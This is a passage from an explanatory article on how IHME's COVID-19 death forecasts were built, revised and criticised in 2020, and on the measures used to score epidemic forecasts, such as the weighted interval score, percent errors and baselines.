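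The researchers changed the weights twice. On 5 April they began averaging three versions of the model. One kept the original weights, another counted a day with one measure as 0.86 and a day with two as 0.57, and the third counted both as full days. On 17 April they replaced these with weights based on estimates of how much each type of order reduced movement, using phone data from Google, Descartes Labs and SafeGraph. For a state that had already restricted gatherings, three weeks without a stay-at-home order added 5.8 days to the count with SafeGraph's weights but 1.7 days with Google's. The covariate was still a count of days without official orders, and phone data determined only how much each order counted.

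### Combining short-range and long-range fits

IHME fitted two kinds of curve and moved gradually from the first to the second as the forecast went further ahead. The first closely followed a state's own deaths, so it did well for the next few days but could be badly wrong by July. The second closely followed the deaths in Wuhan and gave a plausible forecast for July, though its forecast for the next day could be wrong.

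In the short-range fit, the researchers let the multiplier that converts the covariate into a peak date vary widely between places, with a standard deviation of 10 days. In the long-range fit, they set the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 day and kept the product of α and β close to 2, so a state due to peak 29 days after the threshold got an α of about 0.07, the value in the example above.

The researchers combined the short-range and long-range fits by giving the long-range fit a weight that rose in a straight line from zero on the last day of data to one at the end of the forecast. In a 120-day forecast, its weight was 25% on day 30 and 75% on day 90. The forecast for the next few weeks therefore depended mostly on a state's own deaths, while the forecast for June and July depended mostly on the experience of places that had already peaked.

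The first release combined models in which the covariate set the peak date with others in which it set the final death rate. On 5 April the researchers dropped the second type because it did badly in tests on held-back data. Deaths came on average 8 days after hospital admission, so they later used recent admissions to estimate the next 8 days of deaths and gave these estimates a fifth of the weight of real data.

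### The forecasts of March and April

IHME's first release forecast that daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States would exceed 2,300 in the second week of April and drop below 10 between 31 May and 6 June. The forecast fell that quickly because the model used a bell-shaped curve for daily deaths. By the CDC's count, the country averaged about 1,350 deaths a day in May.

IHME repeatedly revised its first forecast of 81,114 deaths. The late April figures come from GeekWire and from the International Business Times article *US Coronavirus Death Toll Estimate Surges To 72,433*, and the earlier ones come mainly from IHME's own announcements.

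| Release in 2020 | Forecast US deaths in the first wave | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 22 April | 67,641 | 48,058 to 123,157 |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563 to 130,666 |
| 29 April | 72,433 | 59,343 to 114,228 |

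The lowest projected totals came on 17 April and between these releases. Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths* gives about 60,400 for 9 April, and KFF's *COVID-19 Models* gives 61,545 for 12 April.

The doubling rule helps explain why the totals moved so much. When 2,000 people are dying each day, a peak three days earlier lowers the count at the peak by about 6,000 and the final total by about 12,000. IHME often changed its estimate of the peak date. In the last week of March, Wuhan was the only place whose deaths had peaked. By 5 April the researchers had added seven regions of Italy and Spain, where deaths had peaked sooner after lockdown than in Wuhan. The forecasts for several states then moved to earlier peaks.

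These new regions were an unrepresentative sample because a region could join the list only once its deaths had peaked. In early April, the list therefore included places that had peaked quickly and left out those where deaths were still rising or had plateaued. An algorithm proposed candidates and experts made the final choice. The list had 19 places on 10 April and 13 on 14 April, including two counties near Seattle.

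IHME's hospital forecasts changed more than its death forecasts, for a different reason. On 5 April it cut its forecast of beds needed at the peak from 262,092 to 140,823, but cut its forecast of total deaths by only 13%. IHME had assumed 11.1 hospital admissions for every death, based on early American data with just 46 deaths. After what it called "a massive infusion of new data", which covered 2,908 deaths, it lowered the ratio to 7.1. The original ratio was so uncertain that even a perfect forecast of deaths would have given hospitals a poor estimate of beds.

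### Overlapping curves

By mid-April, deaths were clearly not falling as quickly as they had risen. IHME's researchers wrote that they did not know why some places, such as Madrid, had a sharp peak while New York and the Italian region of Liguria stayed near their peaks for much longer.

On 17 April, IHME stopped relying on a single bell curve for any location with at least 18 days of data. It fitted one curve as before, then made 13 copies with peaks two days apart, from 12 days before the original peak to 12 days after. It gave each copy a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted copies added up as closely as possible to reported daily deaths. Equal weights on several neighbouring copies produce a flat top, and large weights on the later ones produce a slow decline. For New York, the single long-range curve underestimated deaths, and the combination fitted far better.

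The new method still limited how long a forecast epidemic could last. The last copy peaked 12 days after the original, and 30 days later it would have fallen to about 1% of its height in the example above, so the method could not produce a plateau lasting months. The copies that mattered most for the future were also the hardest to estimate, because the data covered only the early rise of any copy that had yet to peak.

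IHME's forecast of national deaths fell from 68,841 to 60,308 on the day of this change, although Findl and Suárez say the change raised it. IHME attributed part of the fall to the phone data, which suggested that people in some states, especially in the South, had cut their contacts earlier than the model had predicted. The total rose over the next ten days as IHME found "longer (and flatter) epidemic peaks" in several states and daily deaths that were "not falling very quickly after the peak".

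On 27 April Trump cited the previous week's forecast, saying the country was "probably heading to 60,000, 70,000". The next day IHME projected 72,860 deaths by 4 August. GeekWire noted that Johns Hopkins had counted 60,475 by the afternoon of 29 April, which left about 12,400 more deaths for the next 14 weeks. At the late-April pace, that many people would die in about a week.

### Intervals from past errors

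At first the researchers based their 95% intervals on how precisely the data determined the curve's parameters and how much those parameters varied between locations. Both calculations assumed a bell-shaped curve, so the intervals didn't account for the possibility that the shape was wrong.

From 5 April, IHME measured past errors instead. For each location, it fitted the curve to the first day of data and forecast the rest, then repeated this with the first two days, the first three, and so on. It pooled the errors across locations and grouped them by how much data the fit had used and how far ahead the forecast was. With 20 days of data, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of daily deaths was 0.40 one day ahead and 0.61 two weeks ahead. A 95% interval would therefore run from about half to about double the central forecast for the next day, and from about a third to about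 triple at two weeks.

This was a real improvement, because errors in the shape now counted. But the method had three weaknesses, all visible in *Appendix B*:

- The researchers had no record of errors at long range, so they repeated the last available value. A state with 20 days of data got the same percentage margin for late July as for two weeks ahead.
- They used the spread of past errors and ignored the average. If past forecasts had tended to be too low, the intervals did not move up to compensate.
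- When they tested a forecast for one location, the fit could use all the data from the others, including deaths from later dates. A forecaster at the time would not have had those data.

When the researchers switched to this method on 5 April, the national interval narrowed by more than a third.

### The critics and IHME's replies

The biostatistician Nicholas Jewell and the epidemiologists Joseph Lewnard and Britta Jewell published the best-known critique, *Caution Warranted*, on 14 April 2020. They agreed with IHME that hospitals might run out of beds and that stay-at-home orders should continue, but they objected to using the model's numbers to guide policy because it was a statistical model "with no epidemiologic basis".

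Their main complaint was that the model assumed closures worked equally well everywhere and would stay in force. China had imposed tighter restrictions than other countries after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had isolated cases early through widespread testing. Places that controlled the virus first might be a poor guide to places that would struggle to control it.

They also compared the method to Farr's law, an old observation that epidemics rise and fall along a roughly normal curve. Findl and Suárez defend the assumption as reasonable at the time, since earlier epidemics had followed such a curve and Wuhan's roughly had too. Jewell and colleagues objected to this kind of defence because many different curves fit early data, and a second wave after reopening would not fit a bell curve at all. The two curves that lead to 1,800 and 16,500 deaths illustrate their first point.

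Critics argued that death counts were less reliable than IHME suggested. Italy reported only hospital deaths, and in Bergamo excess deaths were several times the official COVID-19 toll. A constant undercount would not change the shape of the curve, but in the first weeks of an outbreak, reporting delays make deaths appear to grow more slowly than they really do, and the model extrapolated from those weeks.

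Jewell and colleagues thought that even the model's wide intervals left out errors in the data and in the choice of model. They pointed to New York, where the forecast had risen by half between 27 and 30 March. They also warned that readers were mistaking the upper bound for a worst case. The model implied that fewer than 5% of people would catch the virus, and if more did, deaths would exceed the upper bound. This is consistent with an infection fatality ratio of 1%, at which the upper bound of 162,106 deaths corresponds to 16 million infections, about 5% of the population. Jewell and colleagues concluded that the model might be reliable only in the short term and that policymakers should consult several models.

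IHME's replies addressed the forecasts' volatility more than the curve's shape. Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, told KQED that the changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". New York's revised figure of 15,546 did fall inside the earlier interval of 5,167 to 26,444. But this defence depends on the intervals being reliable, and Cripps's team in Sydney had found that next-day deaths fell outside them far too often. Murray said that any forecast is only as accurate as its data and that the results would improve as data accumulated. More data did improve the hospital ratios and the date of the peak, but could not show what would happen after governors reopened their states.

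Some forecasts differed too much for data alone to explain the gap. FOX 9's *Washington COVID-19 model based on different assumptions* reported that IHME expected 456 deaths in Minnesota, while a model from the state health department and the University of Minnesota projected 6,000 in its best case and more than 20,000 in a moderate one. IHME's Ali Mokdad said people shouldn't pit models against each other, since all of them showed that distancing was working. That may have been enough for a governor deciding whether to keep people at home, but a hospital could hardly plan around forecasts so far apart.

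IHME's researchers conceded most of what critics had said about the curve's shape. Vos told Quartz that people should watch for a longer tail than the error function would predict. The April paper says the study's main limitation is that deaths in places hit earlier "define the likely trajectory" elsewhere. It also says the forecasts covered only a first wave under continued distancing. Aravkin wrote that many peaks turned out to be wider or more lopsided than a bell curve, and that the assumed shape required distancing to stay in place. He also discussed how hard it is to forecast with a fixed curve while conditions change.

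In *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020), IHME's Emmanuela Gakidou wrote that the May forecasts were much higher mainly because IHME had wrongly assumed that states would keep strict distancing until at least the end of that month. By then IHME had already switched to its hybrid model.

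## Why and how IHME added a SEIR model in May 2020

By the start of May 2020, states were lifting their restrictions, but IHME's bell-curve model projected that deaths would fall towards zero whatever governors did next. On 4 May, IHME began using a SEIR model for the long-range part of its forecast, and its projected US death toll nearly doubled.

### The revision of 4 May

The last curve-fit release, on 29 April, forecast 72,433 deaths by 4 August. The new model forecast 134,475 (95% interval 95,092 to 242,890), which was above the upper end of the old interval, 114,228. GeekWire, in *COVID-19 death projection*, noted that Johns Hopkins had already counted more than 68,000 deaths, so the old forecast implied only about 4,400 more in three months.

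IHME's main explanation was reopening. It expected 31 states to have eased their restrictions by 11 May, and phone data showed people moving around more in most states. Dyer added in *Covid-19*, a news report in the medical journal BMJ, that movement had increased even before any official easing. The new model also accounted for testing, temperature and population density. IHME expected more testing and warmer weather to slow transmission, but not enough to offset the extra contact.

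The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called reopening a "convenient excuse" and said IHME had doubled the estimate because it was obviously wrong. This criticism has considerable merit. Most deaths caused by reopening in late April would have come after 4 May, so reopening can't explain why deaths had already nearly reached the total in the old forecast. On the same day, IHME also raised its forecasts for five European countries, by 10% in Spain and 50% in the United Kingdom, and those forecasts did not yet use the new model.

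*Analysis of the IHME COVID 19 Forecasting Model* (Featherstone, Maddock and Featherstone, 2020) compared IHME's 4 May forecasts with its original ones from March. The forecast had risen by 332% in Massachusetts and 665% in New Jersey, neither of which had a reopening date in IHME's data even at the start of June. It had fallen in Texas, Florida and Tennessee, which reopened early. The comparison includes all of April's revisions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new model, but it shows that the largest increases came where the first wave had been much worse than the curve-fitting model predicted.

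IHME conceded part of this. In its 20 May explanation, it mentioned flatter and longer peaks as well as reopening. In slides he presented in August, IHME's Ali Mokdad acknowledged that the first model "did not predict decline after the peak well". Reopening was still a good reason to change models, because it would affect deaths in June and July.

The May model included the reopenings already under way, but assumed that all other restrictions would stay until infections were very low. For Georgia, which had begun to reopen, it forecast 4,913 deaths, with an interval from 2,013 to 12,125. New York's interval was proportionally much narrower, from 29,248 to 37,136, largely because most of the deaths in its forecast had already happened. The national forecast then rose to 137,184 deaths on 10 May, according to IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020), and to 147,040 on 12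 May, before falling to 143,357 by 20 May.

### Two versions of the hybrid

According to Murray's slides of 3 June, *The IHME COVID-19 Model* (2020), the hybrid used a statistical model to estimate deaths up to the release date and for the next 8 days, and a SEIR model took over after that. In the first hybrid, the statistical model was still the old curve fit.

On 29 May, IHME replaced the curve fit with a spline, a flexible line made of short pieces that join smoothly. Friedman and colleagues describe it as a fit to the relationship between the logarithms of cumulative deaths and cumulative cases. Cases rise before deaths do, so a state's recent cases indicate its deaths over the following days without assumptions about the shape of the epidemic. According to Featherstone and colleagues, IHME argued that this also worked better in places with few deaths.

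| Public releases in 2020 | Deaths to date and 8 days ahead | Later deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March to 29 April | Bell curves | Bell curves |
| 4 to 26 May | Bell curves | SEIR model |
| From 29 May | Spline | SEIR model |

The table simplifies the release dates. Mokdad's slides date the third version from 11 June, but Murray said on 3 June that IHME would release it that week "for some locations". By then the model also used hospital admissions and corrected case counts for changes in testing. IHME probably introduced the third version in stages, so the release date alone may not show which version of the hybrid produced a forecast.

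### From deaths to a transmission rate and back

*Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, 2020), the IHME team's paper on the winter of 2020–21, gives the fullest account of the later hybrid model. The method estimates past transmission from deaths, then projects transmission and deaths forward.

IHME combined reported deaths, cases and hospital admissions into one smooth trend of daily deaths for each state. The researchers drew 1,000 versions of this trend to reflect its uncertainty and ran the remaining steps on each. Murray said his group could fit 250,000 SEIR models in less than an hour.

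IHME then estimated past infections by dividing deaths by an infection fatality ratio for each age group and shifting the result back by the delay between infection and death. If a state had 20 deaths a day and the ratio was 1%, about 2,000 people a day had caught the virus roughly 19 days earlier. Because the death trend extended 8 days past the release date, it covered infections up to about 11 days before release. It did not yet reflect more recent infections.

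**Solve for the transmission rate.** The model is a SEIR model with two infectious groups, one for people in the two days or so before symptoms would appear and one for the days after. The researchers drew the latent period and the remaining infectious period from published ranges. With those fixed, the inferred infections determine how many people were infectious on any day, and the transmission rate β is the only unknown. If 10,000 people were infectious on the day 2,000 caught the virus, and almost everyone was susceptible, β was 0.2. Over a 5-day infectious period, that is a reproduction number of 1. If 2,500 people caught the virus on a later day with the same number infectious, β had risen to 0.25 and the reproduction number to 1.25. (The real equations also raise the number of infectious people to a power, because people in a state don't mix evenly.)

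Gu and the DELPHI group had each chosen a curve shape for how transmission had changed over time and fitted it to data. IHME instead set the transmission parameter β separately for each day to match the data. Its simulation therefore reproduces the inferred past epidemic almost exactly, so a close match with past deaths is not evidence that the model can forecast.

Forecasting depended on the next step, a regression that estimated how the transmission rate, β, had varied with mobility, mask use, tests per person and the season. The regression also included fixed features of each state, such as population density, smoking, altitude and air pollution. For the season, the researchers used the yearly pattern of pneumonia deaths from 2013 to 2019, assuming that COVID-19 would follow it.

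**Project the causes forward.** To get future values of β, the researchers needed future values of everything in the regression that changes over time:

| Input | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|
| Mobility | Predicted from the social distancing orders expected to be in force |
| Mask use | Stays at its latest level |
| Testing | Keeps rising in a straight line, up to 500 tests per 100,000 people |
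| Season | Repeats the average pneumonia pattern |

In the model, orders such as bans on gatherings affected transmission only through their effect on mobility. The researchers adjusted the predicted β according to how well the regression had fitted over the past two to four weeks. They then ran the SEIR model forward, multiplied infections by the fatality ratio to get deaths, and simulated the hospital beds patients would need.

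The regression was the model's weak point because mobility fell in the spring at about the same time as testing expanded and the pneumonia season ended, which made it hard to tell how much each had slowed the virus. When Reiner and colleagues tested the model on data they had held back, pneumonia seasonality was the most useful predictor over some periods and the least useful over others.

### Longer forecasts and the first scenarios

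The SEIR part let IHME forecast much further ahead. On 11 June IHME extended its US forecast to 1 October and projected 169,890 deaths, with a second wave starting in September. Murray told The Daily World that the increase would intensify until early February and that the season would be "a very big driver" of it. Youyang Gu cautioned in the same article that the season's effect was still unclear.

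On 24 June IHME published its first comparison of different policies. It now expected 179,106 deaths by 1 October, or 146,047 if at least 95% of people wore masks in public. Like Columbia, IHME now published several scenarios, only one of which was its forecast.

### Five scenarios for the winter

Reiner and colleagues used data up to 21 September, when the United States had recorded 199,213 deaths, and projected the epidemic to 28 February 2021. They published the results on 23 October. National mask use was 49% when the projections began.

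| Scenario | Distancing orders | Mask use | Total deaths by 28 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate easing | States keep lifting them and never bring them back | Unchanged | 1,053,206 |
| Reference | Return for six weeks when deaths pass the threshold | Unchanged | 511,373 |
| Reference with more masks | As in the reference | 85% | About 416,000 |
| Universal masks | As in the reference | 95% | 381,798 |
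| Universal masks, no new orders | Never return | 95% | About 490,000 |

The threshold for reimposing orders was 8 deaths a day per million people, or 80 a day in a state of 10 million. The researchers based it on the first months of the pandemic, when about nine in ten states had imposed their orders at a lower death rate. They chose a high value because they expected governors to be more reluctant the second time, after seeing the economic damage. They assumed that any state already above the threshold would reimpose orders within a week.

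Because people infected before an order keep dying for weeks afterward, deaths in many states overshot the threshold. In the reference scenario, California peaked at 17.1 deaths per million a day, and the national peak was 9 per million in early January, or about 3,000 deaths a day. With no new orders and no increase in mask use, the national peak was 36.8 per million in early February, or about 12,000 deaths a day. Reiner and colleagues called this a worst case, since it assumed that governors and the public would do nothing new however many people died.

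The projected benefit of masks was based partly on a review of 40 studies, which found that wearers had 40% fewer respiratory infections. As a rough illustration, if that figure held for COVID-19, raising mask use from 49% to 95% would cut transmission by about 23%, enough to lower a reproduction number of 1.2 to 0.93.

For the deaths still to come, the reference scenario's interval ran from 13% below the central figure to 21% above it, and the mandate-easing scenario's ran from 34% below to 47% above. The reference scenario looks more certain because its threshold rule triggers orders sooner when a simulated epidemic grows faster, which holds down the total. But its interval leaves out the chance that real governors would not follow the rule.

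Seasonality mattered even more. Without the seasonal pneumonia pattern, the model projected 101,615 further deaths by the end of winter, compared with about 312,000 in the reference scenario. Around two-thirds of the projected deaths therefore depended on an assumption that nobody could test until the virus had circulated for a full year, as Reiner and colleagues acknowledged.

Reported deaths passed 500,000 on 22 February 2021, so the reference total was close. This is only weak support for the assumptions behind it, because an error in the threshold rule could have cancelled an error in the seasonal effect or in mask use.

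### What IHME kept and what it gave up

IHME still started from reported deaths, so the undercount of deaths also affected the hybrid model. IHME also kept a separate statistical model for near-term forecasts. It gave phone data a larger role, using it to help set the transmission rate.

By June, IHME had completely dropped the bell curve and its assumption that half of all deaths come before the peak. A state's forecast no longer depended on how quickly deaths had fallen in Wuhan or northern Italy.

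Adding the SEIR model meant giving up the simplicity that IHME had defended in March. The hybrid needed an infection fatality ratio, a latent period and an infectious period, along with forecasts of mask use, testing and movement. It left out travel between states and differences in how age groups mix, both of which some other models included.

The hybrid could also produce the very high infection totals that IHME had found implausible in other groups' SEIR models. In the mandate-easing scenario, 153 million Americans (about 46% of the population) would have caught the virus by the end of February, including 71% of people in Arizona.

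## How epidemic forecasts are scored

A forecast of deaths can look accurate by one measure and poor by another, and the researchers who later compared the 2020 models did not all use the same measure. For example, suppose a model forecasts one week's deaths in each of five states, four weeks ahead. For each state it gives a central forecast, a range that should contain the outcome half the time (the 50% interval) and a wider range that should contain it 95% of the time.

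| State | Central forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | Actual deaths | Error | Percent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 700 to 900 | 500 to 1,200 | 1,000 | −200 | −20% |
| B | 600 | 500 to 700 | 420 to 900 | 400 | +200 | +50% |
| C | 220 | 180 to 260 | 100 to 360 | 200 | +20 | +10% |
| D | 90 | 80 to 105 | 50 to 150 | 100 | −10 | −10% |
| E | 6 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 14 | 2 | +4 | +200% |

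The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative error means the forecast was too low. The percent error is the error divided by the outcome. Friedman and colleagues print the formula as the outcome minus the forecast, but the results they report follow the convention used here.

### Scoring the central forecast

The mean error is the average of the five errors with their signs, which is +2.8 deaths. It measures bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low. The mean absolute error is the average of the errors without their signs, which is 86.8 deaths.

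Percent errors put large and small states on the same scale. Ignoring signs, the five percent errors are 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 200%. The median absolute percent error is the middle value, 20%, and the mean absolute percent error is the average, 58%. Friedman and colleagues abbreviate the median as MAPE, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) uses MAPE for the mean, so the abbreviation alone doesn't identify which measure is meant.

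### Scoring the intervals

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. The 50% intervals contained the outcome in states C and D, so their coverage is 40%. The 95% intervals missed only in state B, so their coverage is 80%. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because even perfect 95% intervals would have about a 23% chance of missing at least one of five independent outcomes. Real evaluations use thousands of forecasts, but many of them miss together, for example when no model predicts a wave. The Sydney team found that IHME's early 95% intervals had 30% coverage.

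A forecaster can get high coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals. The weighted interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls it the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts. For a forecast with K intervals, it is

[½ × |outcome − median| + sum over the intervals of (α/2 × width + distance outside)] / (K + ½)

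Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% one. "Distance outside" is how far the outcome lies beyond the nearer end, or zero if it lies inside. For state A the calculation goes as follows:

| Part of the forecast | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Median | ½ × 200 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × 200 + 100 | 150 |
| 95% interval | 0.025 × 700 + 0 | 17.5 |
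| Total | 267.5 / 2.5 | 107 |

The other states score 112.8, 14.6, 5.5 and 2.1, and the average across all five states is 48.4. Scores are in deaths, and lower is better. Narrower intervals for state A, of 790 to 810 and 760 to 840, would have raised its score from 107 to 183. Wider intervals, of 0 to 4,000 and 0 to 8,000, would have raised it to 520. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

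The score also separates into a part for the width of the intervals and parts for outcomes that fall below or above them, which shows whether a model's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The labels for these parts need checking, because *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* gives an example with a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30, and calls the penalty "underprediction" though the forecast was too high.

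An older alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred around 60 and the other around 80, when the outcome is 190. The lower forecast gets the better logarithmic score because it was more spread out and gave 190 a chance of about 1 in 12,000, against 1 in 16,000 for the higher one. The higher forecast gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer to 190. Its score is 88.9 against 105.3 in the figures from their *Correction* (2022), where lower is better. A hospital that had planned beds around the higher forecast would have been better prepared, which is a good reason to prefer the interval score here. The logarithmic score suits cases where a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

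### Comparison with a baseline

An average miss of 87 deaths could be good or bad, depending on how hard the deaths were to forecast. Evaluators therefore compare models with a simple forecast called a baseline. The usual baseline for COVID-19 was that each coming week would have as many deaths as the latest week. For example, if the five states had 850, 500, 260, 70 and 3 deaths in the week before the forecast, the baseline would be those same numbers for every coming week.

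| Measure | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | +2.8 | −3.8 |
| Mean absolute error | 86.8 | 68.2 |
| Median absolute percent error | 20% | 30% |
| Mean absolute percent error | 58% | 30% |

The model has a lower median percent error than the baseline, which needs no model, but a higher mean percent error and mean absolute error. Dividing its mean absolute error by the baseline's gives a relative error of 1.27, so its error is 27% higher.

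Baselines also need intervals, because the weighted interval score of a single number is its absolute error. Without intervals, this baseline would score 68.2, worse than the model's 48.4, only because it did not account for uncertainty. The baseline in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts* has intervals based on past changes in weekly deaths.

Models also skip some states and weeks, and a model that skipped the difficult ones would look better than it was. To allow for this, evaluators compare each pair of models on the forecasts both made, divide one average score by the other, and take the geometric mean of each model's ratios. A model with half the error of a second model and twice the error of a third would have a mean of 1. Evaluators then rescale the results so that the baseline scores 1, and a relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

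The result still depends on the choice of baseline. A "same as last week" forecast is hard to beat when deaths are steady but easy to beat when they are rising or falling fast. It also does badly after a state reports a backlog of old deaths in one week, because it repeats the inflated count. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten baselines on data from forecasting projects and found that the share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline.

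### Total deaths or new deaths

Suppose a country has recorded 100,000 deaths, and a model forecasts that the total will reach 120,000 in six weeks. The total instead reaches 130,000. The forecast was 7.7% too low for total deaths but 33% too low for new deaths, since it predicted 20,000 and there were 30,000. Even a forecast of no new deaths would have been only 23% too low for the total.

Errors in forecasts of cumulative deaths look smaller as the epidemic goes on. If a country had already recorded 300,000 deaths, a forecast of 20,000 new deaths when 30,000 occurred would miss the total by 3%. A model can therefore seem to improve between April and October without forecasting any better.

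Friedman and colleagues base their main results on total deaths, because critics in the press and in academic papers had mostly discussed totals, and because totals are less noisy than daily counts. They report errors in weekly deaths in a supplement. But weekly deaths also avoid most of that noise, and they are the better test of a model's ability to predict.

Absolute errors in cumulative totals build up over time, as Bracher and colleagues point out. A model that is 1,000 deaths too low every week is 4,000 too low after four weeks, even though its weekly error did not grow. Long horizons can then dominate an average across horizons, so it helps to score each horizon separately.

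### Errors that cancel

The mean error of +2.8 deaths makes the model look almost perfect because its forecasts were 200 too low in state A and 200 too high in state B, and these errors cancel. They also cancel when the states are added up, so the national forecast would be 1,716 deaths against an actual 1,702, an error of less than 1%, even though hospitals in state A ran short of beds and those in state B had too many.

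Errors can also cancel over time. A curve that overshoots the peak and then falls too quickly can end up with the right total. The mean error is still useful for detecting bias, such as when a model is too low nearly everywhere, but it is a poor guide to accuracy without an absolute error alongside it.

### Percent errors favour low forecasts

Nobody can forecast fewer than zero deaths, so a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%. A forecast that is too high has no such limit. These are four forecasts for a week in which 1,000 people died:

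| Forecast | Absolute percent error | Symmetric percent error | Error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 164% | 2.30 |
| 500 | 50% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 900% | 164% | 2.30 |

Percent error rewards forecasters for aiming low. If deaths are equally likely to be 1,000 or 4,000, a forecast of 1,000 has an expected percent error of 37.5%, a forecast of 2,500 has 94%, and a forecast of 4,000 has 150%. This affects comparisons between the two kinds of model in 2020. A SEIR model with a reproduction number set slightly too high can overshoot many times over, while a bell curve that ends the epidemic too soon can be off by at most 100%. Using the median error instead of the mean limits the effect of extreme overshoots, but a forecast of half the actual deaths still counts as a smaller miss than a forecast of double.

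The symmetric version divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome, so a forecast of half the outcome scores the same as a forecast of double. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring. The logarithmic error equals the error in the average growth rate, which SEIR modellers try to predict, multiplied by the length of the forecast. Over 28 days, an error of 0.69 means the growth rate was wrong by about 0.025 a day.

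Plain absolute error also penalizes overshooting more than undershooting, for a different reason. Suppose weekly deaths double from 1,000 to 2,000. A forecaster who predicts no growth is off by 1,000, while one who overestimates the growth rate by the same amount predicts 4,000 and is off by 2,000. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European forecasts using logarithms, the rankings of the models changed. The new scores penalized missing the start of a wave more and missing the downturn after a peak less.

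### Small places and large ones

State E had two deaths and a forecast of six. That error of four deaths accounts for more than two-thirds of the mean absolute percent error but less than 1% of the total absolute error. Friedman and colleagues give a similar example, a forecast of three deaths where one person died, which is a 200% error of little practical importance. This is one reason they use medians. They also leave out summaries based on fewer than five places.

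But a median can hide a very large error. If the model had forecast 4,000 deaths in state B instead of 600, the median absolute percent error would still be 20%, while the mean would rise from 58% to 228%. A median across countries also gives a country with 50 deaths the same weight as one with 200,000.

Absolute errors, including the weighted interval score, have the opposite tendency. States A and B account for 92% of the total absolute error in the example. Bracher and colleagues think this is right, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die is worse than forecasting two when four die. Bosse and colleagues reply that such scores give little credit for spotting a wave while the numbers are still small, which is when a warning is most useful. Absolute errors are better for measuring how many deaths a model missed, and logarithms for judging whether it predicted a change.

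### Lining up models with reported deaths

Modelling groups took their death counts from different sources, which often disagreed. For example, a group whose source had 98,000 deaths on the release date might forecast 118,000 in six weeks. Johns Hopkins might have 100,000 on the release date and 130,000 six weeks later. Scoring the published forecast would count the 2,000 deaths missing from the group's source as forecast error. Friedman and colleagues avoid this by shifting each forecast up or down until it matches reported deaths on the release date. In this example, the shift raises the forecast to 120,000 and reduces the error from 9.2% to 7.7%.

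The shift is fair to a group that merely used another data source. It is generous to a model whose curve did not fit the latest deaths, because it removes an error that the public saw on the group's website. It also corrects only the starting level. If a source consistently records 10% fewer deaths, its counts of future deaths will also be about 10% too low, and the shift does not correct this.

The death counts used to score forecasts can also be revised. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts* used Johns Hopkins data as they stood on 16 November 2021 and excluded the two most recent weeks, which were likely to change. It also left out 11 cases in which a state's weekly deaths were negative because officials had removed deaths from earlier counts.

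### Why forecasts need a date

To score a forecast, an evaluator needs the exact numbers the group released and proof of when it released them. A model refitted later will match past deaths well because it was fitted to them. Some groups replaced old forecasts on their websites without keeping them available, so those forecasts could not be scored. Friedman and colleagues screened 386 models and kept seven. Some of the others covered too few countries or too short a period, but most groups had not published dated versions of their forecasts.

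The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect American forecasts. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a public registry that stamps each submission with the time it arrived. At first the Hub's staff copied forecasts from teams' websites, but from May the teams had to submit their own. Each forecast of weekly deaths could include a median and 11 prediction intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. The Hub accepted forecasts, which anyone can check against what happened, but not scenario projections.

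An archive also keeps evaluators from judging models by their most memorable forecasts. If they score only the weeks in which deaths surged, a model that predicts a surge every week will score well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts* warns against this. It scores 79 weeks, beginning in late April 2020, and includes only models that submitted eligible forecasts in at least 47 of those weeks. IHME's curve-fit model was public for only five weeks, so it could not have qualified, and the IHME scores in that evaluation are for the hybrid model.

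## How IHME and its rivals did in the first US wave

Sally Cripps's group in Sydney published two studies of the spring forecasts with colleagues in the United States. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested IHME's forecasts for the next few days in every state, and *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared four models in New York. *Evaluating the Comparative Accuracy of COVID-19 Mortality Forecasts* (Pathak and Williams, 2022) compared IHME's model with Columbia's SEIR model for the whole country, and the University of Texas at Austin's model with that of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

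| Study | Models | What the researchers scored | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchant and colleagues | IHME | Daily deaths in each state, 1 to 4 days ahead | 30 March to 5 May |
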